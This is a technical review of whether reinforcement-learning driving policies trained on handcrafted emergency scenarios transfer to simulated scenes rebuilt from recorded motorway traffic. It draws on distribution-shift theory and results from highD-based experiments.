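# Transfer of driving policies from handcrafted scenarios to recorded real-world traffic

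## Handcrafted scenarios, recorded traffic and the question of transfer

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Researchers in automated driving use it to train a driving *policy*, the learned rule that maps the program's observations to steering, braking and acceleration. Most of this training happens in simulation, where crashes do no damage, so someone must choose the simulated traffic. Engineers often write the situations themselves, and many of these are emergencies, because ordinary traffic contains so few. The question is whether a policy trained on handwritten emergencies also drives well in situations rebuilt from recordings of real traffic, and how much weight a good score on such recordings deserves.

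### Learning to drive from rewards

The vehicle that the policy controls is the *ego vehicle*. Training runs in *episodes*, each a short drive through one *scenario*, meaning a road, a starting state, a goal and the behaviour of the other road users. Many times in each episode the policy receives an observation and returns an action, after which the simulator moves every vehicle forward by a fraction of a second and issues a reward. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total

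$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Wang, Krasowski and Althoff, in *CommonRoad-RL*, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, give each of these terms a concrete form. The observation can include the ego vehicle's speed and steering angle, its distance from the lane centre and the road edges, the distance and time left to the goal, and the gaps and relative speeds to six neighbours (one ahead and one behind in its own lane and in each adjacent lane). The action is either a continuous control input or one of nine combinations of forward and sideways jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Their simplest reward is a sum of four terms:

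$$r = c_{\text{goal}}\mathbf{1}_{\text{goal}} + c_{\text{collision}}\mathbf{1}_{\text{collision}} + c_{\text{off-road}}\mathbf{1}_{\text{off-road}} + c_{\text{time-out}}\mathbf{1}_{\text{time-out}}.$$

Each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the event has happened and 0 otherwise. The coefficient for the goal is a reward and the other three are penalties. A denser version adds small rewards for getting closer to the goal and small penalties for following too closely or straying from the lane centre. The *goal-reaching rate* is the share of test episodes in which the ego vehicle reaches its goal without a collision or other failure. Most comparisons in this field use this rate or a very similar measure.

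This training method treats emergencies like any other situation. A policy learns to brake for a car that cuts in only if it encountered such cars during training and braking earned more reward than continuing.

### Emergencies written by hand

A *critical situation* is one in which a collision will follow unless the ego vehicle acts. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, start from the observation that human drivers very rarely collide for the distance they cover, so logs of everyday driving contain very few dangerous moments. A policy trained on such logs spends nearly all its episodes on low-risk driving. Handcrafted scenarios remove this bottleneck because the engineer controls what the policy experiences and can deliberately include rare, difficult cases. Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic (2025) give this reason for training on scenarios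 in *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*.

UN Regulation No. 157 lists such cases. It sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorway-type roads without driver input. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record. The original text capped the system's speed at 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the cap to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

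The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) describes three critical cases in Annex 3 of the amended text. In a cut-in, another vehicle suddenly merges in front of the ego vehicle. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, which can expose a stationary car it was hiding. In the deceleration case, the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. To simulate one of these cases, an engineer sets the starting speeds, the gap, how fast the other car moves sideways, how hard it brakes and how quickly the braking builds up.

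Some combinations of numbers make a crash unavoidable, and the Annex identifies these with a model of a competent and careful human driver. In the simpler of its two models, the driver needs 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds before the car starts to slow, and 0.6 seconds more to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, the car therefore covers about 19 metres before it starts to slow. For a cut-in, the model treats a *time-to-collision* (the gap divided by the closing speed) below 2 seconds as dangerous. A car closing at 20 km/h on another 11 metres ahead is right at this limit. If the simulated driver still crashes, the case counts as unpreventable. This boundary is useful for building a training set, since a policy learns very little from a situation in which no action can prevent a crash.

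*The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of scenario description. A functional scenario is a description in words ("a car cuts in"), a logical scenario adds ranges for the parameters, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. One logical scenario can yield an unlimited number of concrete ones, so a policy may train on a hundred thousand different cut-ins and still have seen only one kind of event, with the same car always cutting in. This lack of variety is the main reason to doubt that the policy's skill will carry over to recorded traffic.

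*Procedurally generated* scenarios also use no recorded data. An algorithm assembles a road from pieces such as curves, ramps and junctions and populates it according to traffic rules, without anyone scripting a particular event. The scenarios vary in their roads and traffic flow, and danger arises only where the generated vehicles happen to get in each other's way. Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) distinguish handcrafted from rule-generated scenarios in their review in *ScenarioNet*, a platform that converts several driving datasets into one format for simulation. They argue that handcrafted scenarios are often too simple to reflect real road layouts and real drivers, and that they take expertise and time to write, especially with many vehicles. These objections concern realism and effort, and don't settle whether a policy trained on handcrafted scenarios drives worse.

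### What the recordings contain

The best-documented recording of motorway traffic is highD, which Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) describe in *The highD Dataset*. They filmed German motorways around Cologne from a hovering drone, making 60 recordings at six sites. The recordings total 16.5 hours and contain the paths of about 110,000 vehicles. Drivers could hardly notice the drone, so their behaviour is natural. But the camera covered only about 420 metres of road, and vehicles stay in view for a median of 13.6 seconds. The team also flew only by day in sunny, windless weather. Testing a policy on highD therefore covers only short stretches of dry motorway in good light.

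Krajewski and colleagues report that critical manoeuvres occur in the data, mostly tailgating and risky lane changes, but they don't say what share of the data these make up. Their definition is also looser than the one above, because a short time gap to the car ahead counts as critical even when both cars could continue as they are without colliding.

Tenbrock and colleagues searched highD for the situations in the UN Regulation. Because the Regulation then capped speed at 60 km/h, they kept only cases in which the ego vehicle started below 70 km/h, and they counted a braking case only if the car ahead slowed by more than 2 m/s². They found 136 cut-ins and 38 braking cases. A training run that picked its ego vehicles at random from highD would include one of those braking cases roughly every 2,900 episodes. The braking was also mild, reaching at most 3.3 m/s² compared with the 6 m/s² that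 the Regulation specifies, and no car ahead braked to a standstill. The data contain no accidents.

These figures depend heavily on the speed filter. Most vehicles in highD travel at 100 to 130 km/h, and Tenbrock and colleagues note that braking harder than 6 m/s² appears at higher speeds. With the cap now at 130 km/h, the same search would return more cases and harder ones, though it still could not return a crash.

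The two other recordings common in this literature, Waymo Open Motion and nuPlan, come from sensor-equipped cars driving mainly in cities, so they add junctions, traffic lights, pedestrians and cyclists. Li and colleagues put nuPlan at more than 1,500 hours of annotated driving and describe it as one of only two real-world datasets curated for developing and testing planners. They also mention Nocturne, a simulator built on more than 500 hours of Waymo's motion data. Both datasets are far larger than highD, but their episodes are just as brief. Researchers usually run Waymo scenes as nine-second clips and nuPlan scenes as fifteen-second clips. The argument of Ding and colleagues also applies to both datasets, since they are logs of real driving. More hours bring more critical situations, but their share stays small unless somebody searches for them.

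### From a recording to a test

A policy cannot drive in a recording, because the events in it have already happened. In *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios*, Osiński, Miłoś and colleagues (2020) make recorded traffic drivable by rebuilding the scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with realistic vehicle physics. The scenes come from two datasets recorded from above, NGSIM (American highways) and openDD (German roundabouts).

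1. A program scans the log for a manoeuvre: a vehicle that changes lane in NGSIM, or one that drives through a roundabout in openDD.
2. It removes that vehicle and puts the ego vehicle in its place, with the same position and speed. A lane-change scenario starts 5 seconds before the recorded lane change, and a roundabout scenario about 20 metres before the entry.
3. The ego vehicle inherits the recorded driver's task, which is to reach the same lane or leave by the same exit. A simple command such as "turn right" tells the policy where to go. How it gets there is its own affair, since the reward does not pay for imitating the human.
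4. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Every 100 milliseconds the simulator sets them back to the logged positions and speeds.
5. The program scores the outcome. A lane change succeeds if the ego vehicle spends at least one second within 30 centimetres of the target lane, pointing within 10 degrees of its direction. It fails on a collision, on leaving both lanes, or after 10 seconds. In a roundabout the ego vehicle fails if it collides, strays more than 3 metres from the original path, or takes more than one and a half times as long as the human did.

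Step 4 is *log replay*. The alternative is *reactive traffic*, in which a model drives the other cars and responds to the ego vehicle. This is usually the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), a simple formula for following the car ahead. Osiński and colleagues chose replay partly because it guarantees that every scenario has a solution, since the ego vehicle could always do roughly what the recorded driver did. The drawback is that a replayed car will drive into an ego vehicle that brakes where the recorded driver did not.

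The guarantee also affects which emergencies a policy faces. Each recorded episode opens in a position that a human driver had reached, usually by keeping some distance and looking ahead, whereas a handcrafted emergency can open with the ego vehicle already in danger. A policy trained only on handcrafted emergencies may therefore never have practised avoiding danger. Tests that use only recordings may never require a policy to recover from a dangerous position.

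Osiński and colleagues extracted more than 2,000 lane changes and more than 64,000 roundabout drives from the two sources and randomly set aside a fifth for testing. Policies they trained on the recorded scenarios with a bird's-eye view of the road completed 79% of the test lane changes and 86% of the test roundabouts, averaged over three training runs. Because the split was random, the test scenarios come from the same two highways and seven roundabouts as the training scenarios, so the scores measure performance in new traffic on roads used in training.

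Success in this test also captures fairly little of what it means to drive well. The policies generally drove much faster than the humans they replaced. One version, whose input covered only the road ahead, had learned to change lanes immediately and move back if the new lane was occupied. This often worked, and the scoring rule counted it as a success.

Wang and colleagues cut the highD data into 3,000 scenarios of 40 seconds. They follow the same procedure, except that they pick the vehicle to replace at random, whatever it was doing.

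### What "it transfers" could mean

Suppose a policy trained on handcrafted emergencies reaches its goal in 90% of recorded scenarios. Whether this counts as transfer depends on which of three possible figures the 90% is compared with.

A policy's score on recorded traffic can be compared with its score on fresh scenarios of the handcrafted kind it trained on. A lower score on the recordings suggests that *distribution shift*, the difference between training and test scenarios, has hurt the policy. This comparison is weak because the two sets differ in difficulty. If the handcrafted scenarios are emergencies and the recordings are mostly calm, the policy can score higher on the recordings even if nothing it learned about emergencies helped.

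A policy trained on handcrafted scenarios can also be compared with one trained on recordings by giving both the same recorded test. This shows how much performance an engineer gives up by writing scenarios instead of collecting them. The comparison is fair only if everything else about the training matches, and small details can change the result considerably. In the lane-change test of Osiński and colleagues, switching from a dense reward to a sparse one, given only at the end of an episode, lowered the success rate from 83% to 74%. On highD, Wang and colleagues found that the sparse reward did clearly better, possibly because they had not tuned the coefficients of the dense one. A gap of a few points between two policies trained with different rewards therefore can't be attributed to their training scenarios.

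The last candidate is a policy with no skill, such as the *maintain baseline*, which keeps its lane and speed regardless of traffic. Testing it shows whether the scenarios require any driving skill. The result depends heavily on how the scenarios were chosen. In the lane-change scenarios of CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios, the maintain baseline fails every time because it never enters the target lane. Krajewski and colleagues count 0.10 lane changes per vehicle in highD, so at least nine in ten of the human drivers stayed in their lane. If scenarios are built from randomly chosen highD vehicles, the maintain baseline may score well.

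A hypothetical example shows how much the three readings can differ. Suppose the policy above scores 70% on new emergencies of the type it was trained on and 90% on the recordings, where a policy trained on recordings scores 95% and the maintain baseline scores 88%. The policy does 20 points better on the recordings than on the emergencies, but 5 points worse than the policy trained on recordings. Its 2-point lead over the baseline is only $(90-88)/(95-88) \approx 29\%$ of the lead that training on recordings gives. An author could accurately report this experiment as complete transfer, a modest loss or hardly any transfer.

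## What theory says about a change of scenario distribution

A policy's scores on handcrafted emergencies and on recorded traffic are both averages over scenarios. The two scores can differ because the scenarios are different, or because the same scenarios occur at different rates. Writing out the averages shows how much a change of scenarios can change the score, and which failures to expect from each kind of change.

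### Scenarios as contexts

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. A driving test needs a family of such tasks, one per scenario. In a *contextual* Markov decision process, a context $c$ selects one task at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the episode ends. In the version in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the context determines everything except the available actions. In the survey's example of automated vehicles, the location affects the starting state, weather and light affect the observations, the road surface affects how the car moves, and the destination affects the reward.

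Here the context is the scenario. Let $q(c)$ be the probability of scenario $c$ in training, $p(c)$ its probability in testing, and $s(c)$ the probability that a given policy reaches its goal in $c$ without a failure. The expected success rates are

$$J_q = \sum_c q(c)\,s(c), \qquad J_p = \sum_c p(c)\,s(c),$$

with integrals in place of sums if the scenario parameters vary continuously.

The policy observes only part of the context. For example, it can see the road ahead but not whether the driver in the next lane is about to cut in. Training also maximises reward directly and $J_q$ only indirectly. *Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to choose training scenarios for driving, points out that the policy with the highest training reward may not have the best final score.

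Kirk and colleagues define the *generalisation gap* as training performance minus test performance. They advise against relying on it alone, since a policy that acts at random can have a gap of zero. They also think that proving any guarantee of generalisation from the contextual structure alone is almost certainly impossible, because one can construct families of tasks in which the training contexts provide no information about the test contexts. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how $p$ and $q$ are related.

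### How far the two scores can differ

The simplest assumption is that $p$ and $q$ are close. For a fixed policy, the difference between its two scores is

$$J_p - J_q = \sum_c \big(p(c)-q(c)\big)\,s(c) = \sum_c \big(p(c)-q(c)\big)\left(s(c)-\tfrac12\right).$$

Subtracting ½ changes nothing, because $p$ and $q$ each sum to 1 and the extra terms cancel. Since $s(c)$ lies between 0 and 1, the last bracket is never larger than ½ in size, so

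$$|J_p - J_q| \;\le\; \tfrac12 \sum_c |p(c)-q(c)| \;=\; \mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

The quantity on the right is the *total variation distance*. Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) defines it equivalently as the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to any one group of scenarios. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no scenario in common. The bound can't be improved without further knowledge of the policy, because a policy that succeeds in every scenario that is more common in testing and fails in all the others reaches it.

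When $p$ and $q$ share no scenarios, the total variation distance between them is 1, as *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves. The bound then allows the two scores to differ by 100 percentage points, the largest difference possible, so it is uninformative. Handcrafted and recorded scenarios come close to this case. For example, an engineer's cut-ins might take place on a perfectly straight road, with the other car following a smooth formula, and no recorded car moves quite like that. If a program could correctly label 99% of the handcrafted scenarios as handcrafted and 99% of the recorded ones as recorded, the distance would be at least 0.98.

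Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a similar result for classifiers, programs that assign a label to each input. They object that total variation between arbitrary distributions can't be estimated accurately from a finite sample, and that it counts even differences that could never cause an error. They replace it with a distance that considers only the groups of inputs that classifiers of the chosen type can pick out. One can estimate this distance by training such a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. Tiny irregularities in recorded positions make total variation large, but they needn't affect this distance if the classifiers can't detect them.

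The bound also does not account for how similar two scenarios are. A cut-in at 11.0 metres and one at 11.2 metres count as different scenarios, although a policy that handles one will probably handle the other. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses this kind of similarity by approximating how the dynamics and rewards change around a training context, then generating training data for nearby contexts from the approximation.

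Suppose a policy's probability of success changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between scenarios, and one can match the test distribution to the training distribution so that paired scenarios are at most $d$ apart. The training and test scores then differ by at most $L \times d$, even if no scenario occurs in both sets. This bound is weak for emergencies near the limit of what braking can prevent, because a metre of gap can separate a safe stop from a crash, which makes $L$ large.

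### When emergencies become rarer

Moving from handcrafted emergencies to recorded traffic usually changes four things at once: how often the ego vehicle has to act, road shape and traffic speed, how other drivers respond, and how the task and observations are defined. These changes lead to different failures.

A change in how often critical situations occur can by itself change the ranking of policies. The following table illustrates this with invented figures. The maintain baseline fails in every critical situation by definition, and is assumed here to succeed in every ordinary one.

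| | Critical situations | Ordinary situations | Total with 10% critical | Total with 50% critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95% | 75% | 77.0% | 85.0% |
| Policy B | 50% | 99% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Maintain baseline | 0% | 100% | 90.0% | 50.0% |

If $w$ is the share of critical situations, each total is $w\,s_{\text{critical}} + (1-w)\,s_{\text{ordinary}}$. For policy A at $w = 10\%$, this gives $0.1 \times 95 + 0.9 \times 75 = 77.0$. Changing only $w$ can reverse the ranking of A and B. When few situations are critical, policy B leads and policy A scores below a car that never reacts to anything. As the share grows large, B's total falls by almost 20 points and A leads.

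The total variation distance between the two mixtures is 0.4, so no score can move by more than 40 points. The maintain baseline, which has no skill, moves by exactly 40 because its success depends entirely on the kind of situation. Policy B moves by 19.6 points and policy A by 8.0.

Policies A and B tie when about 35% of the situations are critical. Policy A outscores the maintain baseline when that share is above about 21%, and policy B does so above about 2%. The share in recorded traffic may well be lower than all three values. The cut-ins and braking cases that Tenbrock and colleagues found in highD amount to about 0.16% of its vehicles. If 0.16% of situations were critical, the baseline would score 99.8%, policy B 98.9% and policy A 75.0%. The true share could easily be higher, since their search excluded fast traffic, or lower, since not all of these cases required the ego vehicle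 to act. Still, a policy that can't handle emergencies could rank above one that can on a randomly chosen set of recordings.

A policy trained on emergencies can be expected to overreact under this kind of shift. It brakes for cars that pose no threat, and then runs out of time or, under log replay, gets hit from behind. Researchers can check for this by reporting results for critical and ordinary situations separately. Readers can then calculate the overall result for a different mix of situations, which is the idea behind importance weighting.

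### Roads, other drivers and the task itself

A change in road shape or speed takes the policy outside its training range. At the same deceleration, braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs 4.7 times as much road to stop from 130 km/h as from 60 km/h. A policy that learned its following distances in emergencies at 60 km/h would start braking much too late on a fast motorway. One trained only on straight roads has rarely had to steer to stay in its lane, and may leave the road in the first long bend. These failures can occur without dangerous traffic, and they should get worse the further the test conditions are from the training range.

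Some of the drop may not come from the change of distribution. In *Driver Dojo*, Rietsch, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained three standard algorithms on either 100 or 10,000 randomly generated configurations of roundabouts, intersections and motorway sections, and tested them on 100 others from the same generators. They found that even this was very hard. A policy can fail on recordings because it memorised its training scenarios, in which case it would also fail on new handcrafted ones. Testing on new handcrafted scenarios is therefore a useful control, even though they differ in difficulty from recordings.

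A change in how other drivers respond can occur even if the opening scenes look the same. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contains a lemma that separates the two. Let $x$ be the opening scene and $y$ what the other drivers do from then on, with the ego vehicle's policy held fixed. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p(x,y),q(x,y)\big) \le \mathrm{TV}\big(p(x),q(x)\big) + \max_x \mathrm{TV}\big(p(y|x),q(y|x)\big).$$

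The first term on the right measures how much the opening scenes change, and the second measures how much behaviour changes in the scene where it changes most. Matching the opening scenes exactly removes only the first term. The second can still be 1, for instance if the other cars always made room in training and never do in the test.

A policy trained among cars that make room will push into small gaps and collide when nobody yields, while one trained among cars that never yield will wait at a merge until the episode times out. Rietsch and colleagues criticise log replay for this reason.

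Sometimes no policy can do well on both handcrafted scenarios and recorded traffic. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues consider the single classifier with the lowest combined error on two datasets, and note that if this error is large, training on one dataset can't be expected to produce a good classifier for the other. In driving, this can happen when a gap in traffic looks the same in both sets, but the right action is to go in one and wait in the other. A policy that acts only on its current view has to get one of them wrong, though a policy with memory could edge forward and see whether the other car slows down.

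Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a learned rule can fail on test data even when the training and test distributions are close. In one of their examples, training points and test points alternate along a line at tiny intervals. Every training point has the label 0 and every test point the label 1, and the learner can only choose a threshold that divides the line in two. Each set has a threshold that gives no errors, and the two sets are almost the same by the relevant measure, but a rule learned on the training points is wrong on nearly all the test points.

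They show that, in general, a learner with no labelled examples from the test distribution needs both similar inputs in the two sets and a single rule that works on both. It isn't enough that the correct answer for any given input stays the same, a condition known as *covariate shift*. They also show that reweighting the training examples to resemble the test set can make a good classifier much worse. These worst-case results for classification rule out a general guarantee for driving, but they don't imply that driving policies usually fail to transfer.

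The definition of the task can change too. The lane-change test in CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios requires the car to settle into a particular lane, so a policy rewarded only for avoiding collisions could fail it without driving dangerously.

A policy can perform worse when the test encodes observations differently from training, for example by using another value for "no car in this position". *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a bound under which the gap between training and test performance can be small only if the policy's internal representations in testing are close to those in training. An encoding mismatch should lower scores in easy and hard scenarios alike, so one way to check for it is to test the policy on an empty, straight road at a familiar speed, where traffic can't be the cause of a failure.

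### Why emergencies teach more per episode

The best-developed argument for training on rare events comes from Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. A learning algorithm improves a policy by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters. It averages the contributions $X_i$ of $n$ sampled episodes:

$$\mu_1 = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n X_i.$$

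Liu and Feng assume that ordinary episodes contribute zero on average, so they add noise but no information. Setting their contributions to zero gives a new estimate $\mu_2$ with the same expected value as the original estimate $\mu_1$. If the typical squared size of a contribution is also the same in critical and ordinary episodes, the variance of $\mu_2$ is at most $\rho$ times that of $\mu_1$, where $\rho$ is the share of critical episodes.

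They give one in a million as an example value for $\rho$, which means a millionfold reduction in variance. At the highD rate of one braking case in about 2,900 episodes, the reduction would be at least 2,900-fold if only braking cases were informative. Halving the random error of an average takes four times as many samples, so these factors translate directly into training time.

The result assumes that the policy has nothing to learn from ordinary driving. This is roughly true for a policy that already drives well in normal traffic, but false for policy A in the table, which fails in a quarter of ordinary situations and can still learn a lot from them. The estimate $\mu_2$ also keeps each emergency at its natural weight in the average, whereas a training set made up entirely of emergencies gives them a weight of 100%. This changes the goal of training as well as the noise. The change only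 rescales the gradient if ordinary episodes contribute nothing to it; otherwise the two procedures move the policy in different directions.

Liu and Feng add the practical condition that the critical set must contain near misses as well as crashes, because the algorithm has to compare actions that led to a crash with actions that avoided one. This agrees with the argument for leaving unpreventable crashes out of a handcrafted training set.

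An emergency is also useful only while the policy can still learn from it. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) therefore select scenarios by the policy's current prediction errors and drop those it has mastered or can't yet handle. Compared with fixed scenarios and random sampling, they report success rates up to 9% higher in light traffic and 21% higher in dense traffic, with fewer training steps. This supports choosing scenarios for their learning value, but it is weaker evidence for a fixed collection of emergencies, which loses that value as the policy improves.

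### A wrong sense of how often to intervene

The objection to training mostly on hard scenarios is that a policy also learns from its training set how common danger is. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a car that trains mostly on icy roads because they are the hardest. Ice is difficult to see, so the car learns to assume the road is icy and drives slowly even in fine weather.

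They also work out when a change in scenario frequencies matters. It makes no difference to the best action if every test scenario has some chance of appearing in training and the policy's observations so far identify the current scenario with certainty. If a car ahead is already braking hard, the best action is to brake, however rare such cars are. Frequencies matter while the danger is still hidden, as when the vehicle in front blocks the view of a stationary car, or when a driver in the next lane may be about to cut in.

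A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a neighbouring car drifts towards the lane marking before 90% of cut-ins, and in 5% of cases where no cut-in follows. If half the training scenarios are cut-ins, a drifting car means a cut-in with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 95\%.$$

In traffic where 1% of situations are cut-ins, the same calculation gives about 15%. Whether the mistake does harm depends on the reward. If the penalty for a crash is ten times the penalty for needless braking, and braking always prevents the crash, then the policy should brake when the probability is above 10%, and it acts correctly in both settings. If the crash penalty is only five times as large, the threshold is 20%, and the policy brakes in recorded traffic when it should drive on.

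A related result for *contextual bandits*, a simpler problem with a single decision per context, fits this analysis. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a guarantee for learning with a wrong estimate of how often each context occurs. Its bound on the loss includes a term that grows with the total variation distance between the estimated and true frequencies. This term is divided by the number of samples, so more data can offset the error. In this setting, the learner sees the context before it decides, and one reward rule covers all contexts. Neither condition holds for a driver when a nearby driver hasn't yet shown what he will do.

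There is some evidence of the predicted drawback in driving research. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) describes a driving network trained only on the examples with the largest errors, which became safer in rare events but performed somewhat worse in common ones. Liu and Feng themselves warn that overestimating how often others behave dangerously can make a vehicle too conservative.

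Training on difficult scenarios doesn't always make a policy cautious, though. Ye and colleagues briefly trained three copies of one policy, each on a different set of scenarios, then tested them in the same scene. The copy trained on the densest traffic with the smallest safety margins accepted a narrow gap and crashed, while the copy trained on the smoothest traffic slowed early and finished. This result comes from one scene, and they do not claim that any single feature of the training sets caused the difference.

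Jiang and colleagues tested the icy-road case in a racing simulator with invisible black ice, where returns rise with distance and speed. They expected a method that picks tracks where the policy seems to have most to gain to show the policy too much ice. Instead, the method showed it too little, because it favoured tracks without ice, which allow higher returns. On tracks with the true ice frequency, the resulting policy had an average return of 543, the lowest of the four methods. A method that chose the tracks but always drew the ice at its true rate averaged 618.

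Their own method trains on extra ice and corrects for it. At every step, a second simulator copies the car's exact state and redraws the ice according to the true frequency and what the car has experienced so far, and the policy learns from the outcome there. It scored 616 at the true frequency, about the same as the method trained with natural ice. With ice on 40% of the track, it scored 195, compared with 75 for that method. So a policy can train heavily on rare hazards and still account for their true frequency, provided its designers know that frequency and can reset the simulator at will.

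The correction works only if every scenario in the test also has some chance of appearing in training. A training set that contains only emergencies doesn't meet this condition, because it has no uneventful drives.

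## A direct test: trained on emergencies, tested on motorway recordings

Abdelhamid and colleagues used their system, SAD-RL (Scenario-based Automated Driving Reinforcement Learning), to train driving policies only on emergencies, then tested them on scenarios rebuilt from highD. The policy trained on three types of emergency reached its goal in 70% of these scenarios, compared with 92% for the maintain baseline. The master's thesis behind the paper, *Towards Generalizable Automated Driving* (Abdelhamid, 2024), gives several details of the set-up that affect how to interpret these results.

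### What the policy controls

At each decision, the policy in SAD-RL picks one of five manoeuvres: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, keep lane and speed, accelerate in the lane, or brake in the lane. A separate controller, the pilot, turns the choice into steering and acceleration. Once a lane change starts, the policy can't intervene until the pilot has finished it.

This division of labour seems to have been necessary. When Abdelhamid and colleagues let the learning algorithm control steering and acceleration directly, it never reached the goal in a million training steps on a single scenario, and by the end it left the road in almost every episode. They had to switch off part of the safety system for this comparison, which may explain some of the driving off the road. The results below therefore cover only the transfer of manoeuvre choice, not of vehicle handling.

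A *shield*, a set of fixed rules that can overrule the policy, sits between the policy and the pilot. It blocks lane changes where there is no lane and brakes when the time-to-collision with the car ahead falls below a minimum. Abdelhamid did not test the system without the automatic braking, so the braking's contribution to the scores is unknown. It is also unclear whether the maintain baseline used the shield. If it did, the baseline car could still react to the car ahead by braking.

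The reward is sparse. The car gets 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for a collision, leaving the road, running out of time or coming to a standstill. Stopping safely behind a stopped car therefore counts as a failure, even though it would often be right on a real road. An unnecessary lane change does not reduce the reward if the car still reaches the goal. Abdelhamid also tried a denser reward, with terms for following distance and for driving on the right, but dropped it because it slowed learning.

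The other vehicles follow a script in the handcrafted scenarios and repeat their logged trajectories in the recorded ones, so none of them reacts to the ego vehicle.

To choose a learning algorithm, the team compared four standard ones on one braking scenario, all with default settings. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a policy together with an estimate of the reward to expect from each state, reached the goal in over 95% of episodes. A deep Q-network stayed below 45%, and the other two, including the widely used proximal policy optimization, stayed below 1%. A single lane change solves this scenario, so the failures probably reflect poor settings more than a hard problem. The policies in the main experiment were also trained with untuned A2C.

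### Three emergencies and fifty recordings

The handcrafted scenarios follow the three critical cases in UN Regulation No. 157: a lead car that brakes, a cut-in and a cut-out. In these scenarios, the car that cuts in comes from the left lane and then also brakes. In the cut-out, the car ahead moves left and then slows down, revealing another car that is braking. The cut-out usually requires two lane changes to the left, and Abdelhamid considers it the hardest of the three.

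Each scenario lasts up to 20 seconds. Combining the chosen values for the number of lanes, road curvature, speeds, gaps, braking and timing gave about 577,000 scenarios. Abdelhamid randomly drew 1,000 training scenarios and 200 test scenarios of each type from these. The test scenarios are new combinations of the same parameter values, so a good score on them is only weak evidence that a policy could handle a new kind of event.

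The main training runs used only handcrafted scenarios in which an idle ego vehicle crashes. The team also removed scenarios that leave less than 6.5 seconds for a lane change, because the pilot needs about that long to change lanes. The filtering procedure that Abdelhamid prints applies this limit only from the second required lane change onwards, so it keeps scenarios that require one very quick lane change.

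For the recorded set, Abdelhamid extracted 4,000 random scenarios from highD and kept 350, because in the others the goal was too close to the start. He used 300 for training and 50 for testing. The 9% he kept may not be typical of highD. The thesis also doesn't describe separating training and test scenarios by site or recording, so a policy trained on highD may have had the advantage of being tested on roads it had seen in training.

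### The results

The table gives the goal-reaching rate in percent for every policy Abdelhamid and colleagues tested. "Easy" scenarios are handcrafted ones that the maintain baseline can solve, for example because the other car cuts in only after the ego vehicle has passed. Brackets contain 95% intervals calculated from the reported rates.

| Policy or training set | highD (50 tests) | Braking leader (200) | Cut-in (200) | Cut-out (200) |
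|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain baseline | 92 (81–97) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, untrained | 64 (50–76) | 53 | 46 | 24.5 |
| Braking leader only | 70 (56–81) | 95.5 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| Cut-in only | 68 (54–79) | 62.5 | 69.5 | 25.5 |
| Cut-out only | 68 (54–79) | 62.5 | 56 | 61.5 |
| All three types | 70 (56–81) | 74.5 | 65.5 | 54 |
| All three, with easy scenarios | 76 (63–86) | 86 | 68 | 60 |
| All three, with easy scenarios and highD | 82 (69–90) | 94.5 | 69.5 | 75 |
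| highD only | 88 (76–94) | 52 | 61.5 | 16 |

Abdelhamid and colleagues conclude that the policy trained on handcrafted, easy and recorded scenarios together is the most robust, since it is the only one to exceed 69% on all four tests. This describes the table correctly, but no trained policy beat the maintain baseline on the recordings, not even the one trained only on recordings. By the previous section's mixture calculation, the policy trained on all three scenario types outperforms the baseline only where emergencies like the handcrafted ones make up more than about 11% of situations.

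Whether the policy trained on all three emergency types transferred depends on what it is compared with. It averaged about 65% on new emergencies and scored 70% on recordings, so its score did not drop. On the recordings, it scored 18 points less than the policy trained on highD, 22 points less than the maintain baseline, and 6 points more than random actions.

Training on a wider variety of emergencies made little visible difference to the score on the recordings. Training on all three types gave 70%, the same as training only on lead vehicles that brake. The score rose only when the training set included scenarios in which doing nothing was enough.

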